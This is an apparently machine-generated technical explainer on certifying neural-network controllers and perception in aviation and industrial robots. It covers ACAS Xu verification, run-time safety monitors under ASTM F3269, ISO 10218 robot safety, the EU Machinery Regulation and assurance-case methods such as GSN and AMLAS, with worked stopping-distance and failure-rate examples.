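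Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of encounters through time. The verifier starts with ranges for the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, and works out every advisory the networks could give within them. It then uses equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible state at the next step, and repeats the process. If no set includes a collision, the system is safe for all the starting states, provided the equations are right. Where a set crosses the boundary between two advisories, the verifier must follow both. Its bounds also loosen at each step, so it may report a collision that could never happen.

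Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. They assumed that sensors were perfect, every advisory was obeyed immediately and the intruder flew straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the original networks allowed a collision. The networks came from an early prototype, but the result is strong evidence that a network can satisfy many separate properties and still fail at its main task.

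Verifiers can now handle some small control loops. In one 2026 benchmark, they had to determine whether a learned controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Two tools solved all 80 cases, while the others that reported results proved none. The benchmark approximates the quadrotor's physics with a small neural network, so a proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as that approximation is accurate.

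### Using the network only where it agrees with the table

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the original table. They divide the inputs into small boxes and use a verifier to check that the network can give only advisories that the table allows in each box. The aircraft uses the network in boxes where the proof succeeds and the stored table entries in the rest. Werner and colleagues describe this arrangement, called a Safety Net, as a way to save memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

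Before flight, engineers decide for each box whether the aircraft's computer will use the network or the table. In flight, the computer finds which box the encounter is in and follows that decision, so it does not have to check whether an advisory looks reasonable.

The memory saved depends on how often the proof succeeds. With a 2.4 GB table, a 120 MB limit and 3 MB of networks, at most about 4.9% of the table can be stored, so the proof must succeed for at least 95% of it, or slightly more once the list of boxes takes up memory. Storing each score in two bytes instead of four would lower the required share to about 90%. Julian and colleagues report that an earlier table, for the version used on crewed aircraft, lost no appreciable performance from this change.

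The hybrid also solves most of the completeness problem under DO-333, because the table specifies the acceptable advisories for every encounter. Evidence about the table's safety then largely applies to the hybrid, but the two can still behave differently. Where a box lies on the boundary between two advisories, the table may allow either, and the network may choose differently from the table at successive steps. If the table permits a collision, the hybrid can reproduce it. The method also needs a trusted table, which nobody has for recognising a runway.

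## Conventional safety monitors around a learned controller

In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, engineers decide before flight where the aircraft may use its network. That decision can also be made during flight, by a run-time monitor that switches from the learned controller to a simple backup when the aircraft is at risk of violating a limit. The monitor checks only whether the aircraft can still respect the limit, not how the network reached its command.

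The Simplex architecture runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but is hard to verify, while developers build the other conservatively so that they can verify it fully. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the aircraft standard of that name, reports that Seto and colleagues named the architecture in 1998 and that Sha described it in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity". According to *Certified Control* (2021), engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of that set. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, in which a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

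### When a drone has to switch

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone at 20 m/s towards the boundary of its permitted area. The backup controller can brake at 5 m/s², but braking starts 0.5 seconds after the monitor detects the problem. The drone covers 10 metres during the delay and then needs v²/2a = 40 metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 50 metres before the boundary. At 10 m/s, 15 metres would be enough.

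The 50 metres include no margin for anything going worse than planned:

| Assumption | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay, full braking, exact position | 50 m |
| Position may be wrong by 3 m | 53 m |
| Tailwind reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| Learned controller accelerates at 5 m/s² during the delay | 61 m |
| All three problems together | 77 m |

If all three problems can occur together, the monitor has to use the last row, since nobody can rule out that a learned controller will accelerate at the worst moment. But if the controller normally turns round 60 metres from the boundary, the monitor will interrupt every turn, although none would have taken the drone outside its area.

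### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM first published F3269 in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers uncrewed aircraft and may also suit parts of crewed ones. It calls any component that has not gone through accepted design assurance a "complex function", whether or not the component involves machine learning. Four assured components surround the complex function.

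The input manager checks incoming data. If the drone's satellite receiver reports a jump of 40 metres in a tenth of a second at a speed of 20 m/s, the position is inconsistent with the speed, and the input manager should not pass it on as trustworthy. The safety monitor uses the checked data to decide which controller should be in control. The switch carries out that decision and must always have exactly one source of output. The recovery function is the backup, and its output must be ready when it is selected. In the design that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the backup therefore computes a safe response continuously, even when it is not in control.

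ASTM separates the limit from the point at which the monitor acts. For the drone, the limit is the edge of the permitted area, which ASTM calls a predefined bound, and crossing it means that the whole arrangement has failed. The monitor acts at the trigger threshold, the line 50 or 77 metres inside that edge. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as in the calculation above.

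They must also work out the arrangement's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works everywhere except under bridges, and its backup can brake properly only in winds below 12 m/s, the drone may not fly under bridges or in winds of 12 m/s or more.

If the monitor hands control back as soon as the drone has stopped, the learned controller may head for the boundary again, and control will pass back and forth. A designer could prevent this "chattering" by having the monitor wait until the drone is 100 metres inside its area. ASTM treats preventing chattering as a best practice, not a requirement. It treats an acceptable false-alarm rate the same way but gives no figure, so each developer has to set one in the specification.

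One of ASTM's worked examples, a ground-collision system, has no learned component, and the complex function is the pilot. The system pulls the aircraft up when impact is imminent, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has fitted a version to its F-16s. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another example, an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. An assured recovery function guards it, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot as a second safeguard.

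### Less rigour for the learned part

The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of the function they protect, such as level A for a level A function. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that current development practice could then allow level C for the complex function, but nothing lower. A developer can take this reduction only once, so if the design of the wider system has already lowered the function's level, adding a monitor does not lower it again.

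The reduction to level C is of limited help for a neural network, because level C still requires traceable low-level requirements. Level D does not, but the reduction doesn't go that far. Easier updates may be the larger practical benefit. ASTM intends to let developers change the complex function after certification with little new approval work, so a team could retrain its network without redeveloping the monitor.

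ASTM also advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor controller. The more often the monitor has to act, the more often it will fail to do so, as with the reactor's pressure trip.

### Independence and a reachable safe state

The reduction depends on the learned part being unable to disable its monitor. If both run on one processor, a fault in the network's software could overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processing time, so engineers have to separate them. Fenn and colleagues also point out that if the monitor uses data that the learned function's own software has already cleaned up, that software needs the monitor's assurance level.

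Shared sensors also link the monitor to the controller. Suppose the drone's only satellite receiver places it 60 metres further inside the boundary than it really is. With a threshold of 50 metres, the monitor will switch 10 metres after the drone has left its area. The check for sudden jumps would also miss a steady error like this, so the monitor needs a second source of position data.

The backup must also be able to reach a safe state in time. A multirotor drone can hover until its battery runs low. For an aeroplane, one possible backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, with a radius of V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so the turn may not fit in a narrow valley. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must start the turn at least that far away, plus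 the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

### Whether regulators accept a lower level

In its 2024 guidance, EASA says developers should not reduce the assurance level of items within a machine-learning constituent, though it will revisit this limit as it gains experience. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule broadly to mean that developers cannot reduce a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. They report that the FAA also allowed no such reduction when it agreed a means of compliance for Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function, a small neural network that suggests altitudes to pilots.

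The disagreement matters most for critical functions. Under the allocation that Fenn and colleagues describe, a learned elevator controller could be level C behind a level A monitor. If the controller has to stay at level A, EASA will not currently accept it, even if the monitor would make the aircraft much safer.

Neither precedent quite settles the question. EASA's sentence concerns items inside the constituent and does not mention a conventional monitor outside it. The cruise-level function was already at level D because the pilot makes the decision, so there was almost no room to lower the level, and the case did not test a monitored controller. Collins Aerospace's own *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had argued that the right architecture can keep a learned component's unexpected behavior from affecting safety.

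Fenn and colleagues allow the reduction only if the monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and this requirement is the best argument for the regulators' caution. A boundary monitor can come close to meeting it because it measures the drone's position and speed, regardless of why the drone is approaching the boundary. A monitor for a sign-reading network cannot, so a blanket refusal looks stricter than necessary for the drone but reasonable for the sign reader.

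### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails blends the two sources of commands instead of switching abruptly between them. It simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then sends the aircraft this command:

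(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. If β were 0.1 per metre, the pilot's command would have a weight of 95% at a margin of 30 metres and 63% at 10 metres. When the margin reaches zero, the backup has full control.

During five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, but when the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g. This overshoot cannot occur in the mathematical model behind the safety proof, which treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air whose acceleration approaches the commanded value without exceeding it. Because the proof holds only for the model, a designer who needs a true limit of 4 g has to set the commanded limit somewhat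 lower. In earlier tests, a quadrotor under the same kind of monitor stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

This is good evidence that the method works on a real, fast aircraft, but 14 passes are few. Even if they were independent samples of one kind of encounter, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than 19% of such encounters. Also, the complex function was a human pilot. The blending formula treats a network's commands the same way, but a network might issue commands that no pilot would, such as reversals many times a second.

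Tests that deliberately attack the limits also cannot show how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary flying. Measuring that takes many hours of normal operation, and the acceptable rate is low. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor takes over unnecessarily about once every three hours. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay and therefore 4 metres to the drone's switching distance.

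### When the monitor needs to see

Conventional sensors can measure position, altitude and acceleration, but a monitor can detect a missed sign only if it can recognise signs itself.

A monitor can sometimes check a network's output against an independent measurement. If a network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images of a runway, a conventional program can compare the result with satellite navigation and a surveyed map. Industrial robots can often avoid recognition, because a laser scanner measures how close a person is without identifying what it has detected. A surveyed map can't be used to check for temporary obstacles, such as a truck that has just broken down on a taxiway.

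A separate sensor can instead check the network's operating conditions, such as light or rainfall, so that the monitor can reject the network's output outside its operational design domain. This is ordinary engineering, but it covers only the conditions that somebody listed. Jha and colleagues, whose objection Fenn and colleagues discuss, argue that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's. They would have the monitor build a model of the surroundings from the same inputs as the main system, which means giving up separate sensors.

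Other detectors try to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly, by estimating how far an image lies from the training data. Fenn and colleagues point out that many of these detectors are also machine-learned. The developer must then assure a second learned component, and to a higher level than the first, because it is part of the monitor.

Such detectors are also hard to use because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones. Among a million images, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 familiar ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. The five it misses violate the condition that the monitor must catch every failure. The detector might still be useful as a prompt for the pilot to look outside, if the developer could reduce the false alarms.

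Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss errors on familiar ones. A network may fail to recognise a sign with glare even when the image closely resembles those in its training set. The network's own uncertainty estimate is no safeguard either. One proposed design replaces an uncertain estimate, such as one of road friction, with a safe worst-case value. Fenn and colleagues object that a network can give a wrong estimate with high confidence, in which case the replacement never happens.

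Another proposal, from research on cars, enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object. The enlargement depends on how well the boxes matched the real objects during training, and a proof shows that the larger box will contain the whole object for any degree of overlap above zero. This method handles slightly misplaced boxes but not objects that the network misses, since they have no box to enlarge.

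## Industrial robots under ISO 10218

Industrial robots have long had conventional monitors like those proposed for learned aircraft controllers. An ordinary robot program can swing an arm the wrong way if somebody mistypes a coordinate, so manufacturers put the functions that protect people in separate controls. ISO 10218 sets the requirements for these controls. A learned motion planner fits this arrangement fairly easily, but a neural network that has to detect people does not.

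### The robot and the cell

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot, meaning the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. Part 2 covers the robot application, which adds the gripper or other tool, the workpieces and the task program. An application with safeguards for people is called a robot cell. Nelson Shea, who led the working group that revised the standard, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a cell doesn't need a fence, because laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

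The robot's manufacturer has to meet Part 1, and the integrator, the company that builds the cell, has to meet Part 2. A factory owner who buys an arm and a gripper and assembles the cell is also an integrator, but may not realise it.

Responsibility for a learned planner depends on who supplies it. If the manufacturer sells the planner as part of the robot's controller, it falls under Part 1. If an integrator installs it as the task program, it falls under Part 2, and the integrator must assess how it could hurt someone.

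### What the 2025 edition changed

According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. One of them, monitored standstill, checks that a robot stays still while it waits with its motors powered. Others limit the robot's movements so that it can stop within a set time or distance.

ISO also moved most of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for people and robots working in the same space, into Part 2. The new text avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe to share. A small, slow arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. The standard describes three ways to share a space:

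- In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it.
- Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure.

For the last method, Part 2 limits both force and pressure. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that force usually matters most for contact with a broad, padded surface, and pressure for contact with an edge. The standard also distinguishes a hand trapped against a table from an upper arm that the robot pushes aside.

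The 2025 edition is also the first to require a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article by a committee member from Analog Devices. An intruder who raises a stored speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 m/s removes a protection without damaging any hardware. New communication rules cover accidental errors. Designers usually assume that the network is unreliable, so the sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message, and the receiver stops the robot if a message arrives late, damaged or out of order.

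### Performance levels and redundancy

ISO 10218 relies mainly on two machinery standards for the design of safety controls: ISO 13849-1, which uses performance levels, and IEC 62061, which uses safety integrity levels. Part 1 of ISO 10218 also refers to the system and hardware part of IEC 61508 but not to its software part, so robot makers get most of their software requirements from the two machinery standards.

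In place of the 2011 edition's uniform requirement, Part 2 now gives each function its own default, as these examples from IBF Solutions show:

| Safety function | 2011 edition | 2025 default |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button | PL d with category 3, or SIL 2 with fault tolerance 1 | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, which a scanner or gate triggers | same | PL d or SIL 2 |
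| Enabling function, which allows movement only while a person holds a switch | same | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | same | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop probably has the lowest default because it works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels. For most robots, Part 1 still accepts this architecture, but a manufacturer can now show a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour instead, according to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025). A category 2 design, which has one channel and automatic tests, can then be enough. According to the committee member from Analog Devices, such a design meets this limit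 if its mean time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and the tests detect 90% of such failures. A two-channel design has to meet only the ordinary PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The committee member had objected to mandatory redundancy because systematic failures are a greater concern than random ones in complex technology. The new failure-rate limit doesn't address systematic failures either.

Part 1 also sets lower requirements for weak robots, which it calls Class I. All others are Class II. A Class I robot's moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, its tool moves at no more than 250 mm/s, and its arm can exert a force of at most 50 N. The robot must be physically incapable of exceeding these values, so a manufacturer cannot use a software limit to qualify. Class I safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve.

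The lower level can limit what the integrator can claim for the whole application. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that has to stop both a PL b robot and a PL c gripper. An integrator who knows only these levels can claim no more than PL b for the combined function. An application that needs PL d therefore requires better robot controls or an independent external safety function.

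### A learned planner behind fixed limits

Suppose a neural network plans how an arm moves parts from a bin to a conveyor. The network receives camera images and sends target positions to the robot's ordinary controller, which drives the motors. A separate safety controller reads the joint sensors, calculates the tool's speed and position, and compares them with stored limits. If the network commands 1.5 m/s where the limit is 1.0 m/s, the safety controller triggers a protective stop.

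The network needs no performance level of its own, as long as it cannot change the limits, block the stop or interfere with the sensors. Most robots are safe once they stop, so this is more lenient than the level C that Fenn and colleagues would require of a monitored aircraft controller.

As with the drone's boundary, the integrator must set the limits for the worst command the network could send. If the planner accelerates as hard as the motors allow, the arm will briefly exceed its speed limit before the brakes take effect.

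### Hazards that speed and force limits miss

Suppose the planner opens the gripper too early, while the arm is carrying a steel part at 1 m/s, 1.5 metres above the floor. The part lands about half a metre further on, possibly on someone's foot, even though the arm has stayed within its speed, position and force limits. Ferraro and colleagues describe a load-holding function at PL d that works independently of the robot's protective stop. An integrator could also have the safety controller allow the gripper to open only above the conveyor.

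Stopping the robot can cause the same accident if the gripper needs power to hold the part. IBF Solutions notes that the 2025 edition requires a normal stop to be safe, for example by not releasing the load unintentionally.

Sharp tools are a hazard even on a Class I robot. The standard assumes that the robot's 50 N force acts on at least half a square centimetre, which gives a pressure of at most 100 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues report that both figures are below the onset of pain for every part of the body studied at the University of Mainz. But a one-square-millimetre screwdriver tip would press with 5,000 N/cm² at the same force. The robot's class covers the arm without its tool, so the integrator has to assess the screwdriver under Part 2.

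The planner may also choose the wrong object. If it picks up a bottle of acid instead of a bottle of water, the safety controller still measures an acceptable speed and position. ISO excludes the hazards of loads such as acids and molten metal from both parts of the standard, so the integrator must deal with them separately. A barcode reader or a scale could check each object before the robot lifts it. If preventing injury depends on that check, it becomes a safety function and needs a performance level too.

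### How far away a person must be

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. A simplified version of the formula for the minimum distance is:

S = vₚ × (tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ × tᵣ + d + a

Here vₚ is the person's speed, vᵣ is the robot's speed, tᵣ is the time between the person reaching the limit and the robot starting to brake, and tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. The term d is the distance the robot travels while braking. The allowance a covers measurement errors and how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them.

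Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. The right-hand column adds 0.2 seconds for a slower perception system:

| Contribution | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
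| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

The extra delay adds 0.52 metres because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. A neural network that processes ten images a second can cause this delay if it needs two more images to confirm a detection. For an arm that can reach 1 metre in every direction, the floor area to keep clear grows by more than half.

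A learned planner can also increase the minimum distance. The calculation assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed until it brakes. If the planner can accelerate the arm at 5 m/s² during the original 0.1 seconds, the arm reaches 1.5 m/s and, with the same braking force, the minimum distance rises from 1.09 to about 1.54 metres. If the robot picks up an unexpectedly heavy part that increases both stopping time and stopping distance by 20%, the minimum rises only to about 1.22 metres. Part 1 has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, so an integrator can start from measured values, but these must cover the heaviest load and the least favourable movement the planner could choose.

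Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s in advance, with the same deceleration and allowances, shortens the distance to about 0.51 metres. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter stopping time, because the person keeps walking while the robot stops.

### When a network has to detect the person

A neural network that triggers the protective stop has to support that function's full performance level. A laser scanner reaches that level more easily because it stops the robot for any object, so its maker can test it with standard objects of known size and reflectivity.

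Certified three-dimensional sensors have used the same approach. SICK's safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, is certified to PL c. TÜV Rheinland certified Veo Robotics' FreeMove, which combined several such cameras, to PL d with category 3. FreeMove treated any space hidden from its cameras as occupied. Such products show that a complex vision system can reach PL d, but their certificates are based on distance measurement and provide little evidence about whether a trained network will recognise a crouching person in dark clothes.

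A developer could try to show this statistically. Suppose ten people approach a robot each hour, and the developer wants the network to cause at most one missed stop in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. The network may then miss at most one approach in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. A thousand cells could collect these in about four months while a certified scanner protected the people, and the scanner's records would help reveal what the network missed. But after retraining the network, the developer would have to show that the old results still applied.

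Even a successful test would not be enough for a performance level, because ISO 13849-1 also requires measures against systematic failures. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German statutory accident insurers, concludes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. A certificate for a learned detector should therefore specify the people, postures, clothing and lighting it covers, as well as the version of the weights, because a failure rate for the camera and its processor does not include this information.

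Developers can use learned perception more easily when it only adds caution. A network might slow the robot when someone seems about to enter the cell, while a certified scanner still triggers the protective stop. If the network misses the person, the scanner provides the same protection as it would without the network. DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, accepts AI in assistance systems that support people but does not count these systems as safety functions.

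The opposite arrangement is much more demanding. Suppose the scanner stops the robot 20 times an hour for passing carts, and the integrator lets a network override the stop when it identifies a cart. The network can now cause an injury by misclassifying a person as a cart, so it is part of the safety function even though the certified scanner is still there.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of learned components

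The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components. According to the European Parliament's summary, the same requirement applies to vehicle-servicing lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The regulation's introduction cites self-evolving components' data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for the extra scrutiny. If a third party has already assessed such a component separately, the maker of a machine does not need another third-party assessment just because the machine contains it.

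The technical requirements are also not limited to safety components. An autonomous machine with self-evolving control logic must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". A safety controller can enforce the movement space with position limits, but it has no comparable way to check that the robot is keeping to its task. For example, a robot could pick up a bottle of acid by mistake without leaving the permitted space.

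The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems in these machines must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. A machine may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A planner that learned to raise its own speed limit would break this rule.

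The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether a model with fixed weights counts. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the model learned its behaviour and can respond to patterns it has not seen before. The stated concerns about data and opacity support this reading, since they apply equally to a model with fixed weights.

The wording supports a narrower reading. The regulation's introduction excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed automated functions, and a frozen network cannot learn in service. Elsewhere, the introduction asks manufacturers to assess risks from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* likewise illustrates the category with an algorithm that continuously updates. However, nobody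 programmed a trained network's decisions in the usual sense, so the exclusion does not clearly cover it either. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but a manufacturer would take a considerable risk by relying on it. (Intertek has a commercial interest in the broader reading, since it sells assessments.)

The answer may matter less for person detectors. Protective devices designed to detect people belong to the regulation's other group of high-risk products, whose manufacturers can avoid third-party assessment by fully applying harmonised standards. A learned detector is unlikely to qualify for that exemption while no harmonised standard covers the machine learning.

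Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. The editors had not yet fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding.

The law has changed several times. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists a 2023 correction that moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, and a 2024 amendment on emergencies. The most important change for AI is the July 2026 amendment, which requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards or common specifications for AI exist under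 the machinery rules, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act to obtain a presumption of conformity.

ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 1, has a table that matches its clauses to the requirements of the old Machinery Directive, including the one on the safety and reliability of control systems. The new Machinery Regulation adds rules on self-evolving behaviour to that requirement. Even if the robot standard is listed under the new regulation, its presumption of conformity may therefore not cover a learned component.

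Retraining can also shift legal responsibility to the factory. If a factory retrains a robot's network in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a hazard that requires significant new protection, the retraining counts as a substantial modification. The factory must then carry out a new conformity assessment.

### Mobile and humanoid robots

Part 1 counts an arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot if it works where the public has no access, such as in a factory, warehouse or laboratory. The definition is broad enough to include a humanoid that moves boxes, but ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of its movement around the building. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks.

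Moving the base also changes the separation distance. If a platform drives towards someone at 1.5 m/s while its arm extends at 1.0 m/s, the tool approaches at 2.5 m/s. If the person is also walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, each extra 0.1 seconds of perception delay adds 0.41 metres, compared with 0.26 metres for the arm alone. The platform also takes time to brake, and a limit on the arm's speed relative to its base does not account for the platform's speed. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the 10 kg limit for Class I includes the moving base, so such robots will rarely qualify.

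A protective stop that cuts motor power may leave a wheeled robot standing, but a humanoid can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The humanoid has to keep its balance controller running to stay upright, so the controller may become part of the safety function. If the controller is a neural network, a conventional monitor needs another way to bring the robot safely to the ground. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. The Machinery Regulation already requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn, so manufacturers must deal with falls before that standard exists.

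## Arranging the evidence into a certification argument

An applicant with test results, proofs and a run-time monitor still has to show the authority that this evidence is enough. Under DO-178C, the applicant agrees on a plan with the authority at the start and reports at the end that the work met every objective. The alternative is an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

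### From the plan to the closing summary

A company developing the stall-protection software at level A would first send the authority a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The plan describes the system, gives the software's level and the reasons for it, and explains how the company will meet the objectives. It also declares anything unusual, such as a code generator that needs qualification or a method that DO-178C does not cover. Four more detailed plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.

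During the project, the company keeps its requirements, reviews, test results and problem reports, and the authority may inspect them at several points. At the end, the company submits a Software Configuration Index, which identifies the exact version of everything in the product, and a Software Accomplishment Summary. In the summary, the company compares the work with the plan, lists the known faults that remain and their effect on safety, and declares compliance. If the plan required a second engineer to check every test result and nobody did this for one module, the company has to report that in the summary.

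In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway call this checklist-based compliance. The applicant and the authority negotiate how to meet the objectives, but not what the objectives are. Daw and Holloway consider this efficient in mature fields, where people agree on the objectives and how to meet them.

An applicant doesn't have to explain why meeting the objectives makes the software safe, because the committee that wrote DO-178C already settled that question. This saves a lot of repeated work for ordinary code, but it can hide a problem when the software is a neural network. One test can give the inference code 100% MC/DC, so a company could truthfully report that objective as met without considering whether the figure is still meaningful.

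### An argument for the sign detector

In an assurance case, the applicant must write out the reasoning. Engineers often draw it in goal structuring notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the engineers divide that claim into smaller ones, and a solution refers to evidence. Other boxes record context, assumptions and justifications.

The network that warns pilots about no-entry signs could have this argument:

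| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The system misses at most 2 in 10,000 no-entry signs |
| Context | Taxiing at up to 30 knots, in the listed light and weather |
| Assumption | An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight |
| Strategy | Argue from recorded approaches to the installed system in service |
| Goal 2, supporting goal 1 | The trained system meets the target on recorded approaches |
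| Solution for goal 2 | 15,000 independent approaches without a miss |
| Goal 3, supporting goal 1 | The program on the aircraft gives the same warnings as the trained system |
| Solution for goal 3 | Comparison of their outputs on the same images |
| Goal 4, supporting goal 1 | The recorded approaches represent those in service |
| Solution for goal 4 | None yet |

GSN marks a claim like goal 4 with a small diamond to show that it still needs support. The layout also helps a reviewer spot evidence that does not fit its claim. For example, a low miss rate on single images would not support goal 2, since the system could still miss most signs with glare. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a record together with a verifiable statement of what it shows, so a file of test results alone is not evidence.

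The assumption of two signs per flight comes from Pai, who starts with a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight and halves it to get the target for each sign. On routes where an aircraft typically meets four signs per flight, the system can satisfy goal 1 and still miss twice as many signs per flight as the safety assessment allows. If the assumption is written down, an airline can check it against its own routes before buying the system.

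### AMLAS builds the argument during development

Engineers can reuse the outline of a good argument as a pattern, with blanks for the details of each system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a method with a pattern for each of its six stages. They illustrate it with a network that detects road signs for a self-driving car.

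In stage 1, the engineers set the scope by working out how the detector could violate the car's safety requirements. For example, the car may enter a junction at speed if the detector misses a stop sign, or brake abruptly on a motorway if the detector applies an exit-lane sign to the main carriageway. This stage provides the argument's top claim and context.

In stage 2, the engineers translate these requirements into ones that a network can meet, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance and a maximum error in a sign's position. They must also argue that the translation is faithful. A miss rate alone would not be faithful, because it does not account for the misplaced exit sign.

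In stage 3, the developers add the claim that the data are suitable for training and testing against those requirements. In stage 4, they justify their choice of model and how they trained it. In stage 5, they test the model on inputs it has not seen. If it fails in heavy rain, they may need to return to stage 2 for a stricter requirement and to stage 3 for more rainy images.

Stage 6 covers the model inside the working car. In the example, detected objects go into a database of limited size, which has to merge or discard some of them. The car could drive past a stop sign that the detector had correctly recognised because the database had dropped the entry, and tests of the network alone would not reveal this problem.

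AMLAS mainly covers models trained in advance on labelled examples, not language models. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published uses in satellite wildfire detection, automatic braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment advice. These uses show that engineers in very different fields can apply its argument patterns, but not that doing so made the systems safer.

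UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance, its interaction with people and its monitoring in service. It lists the topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but leaves the form of the argument to the developer. A developer could use AMLAS for the part of the case that concerns a learned component.

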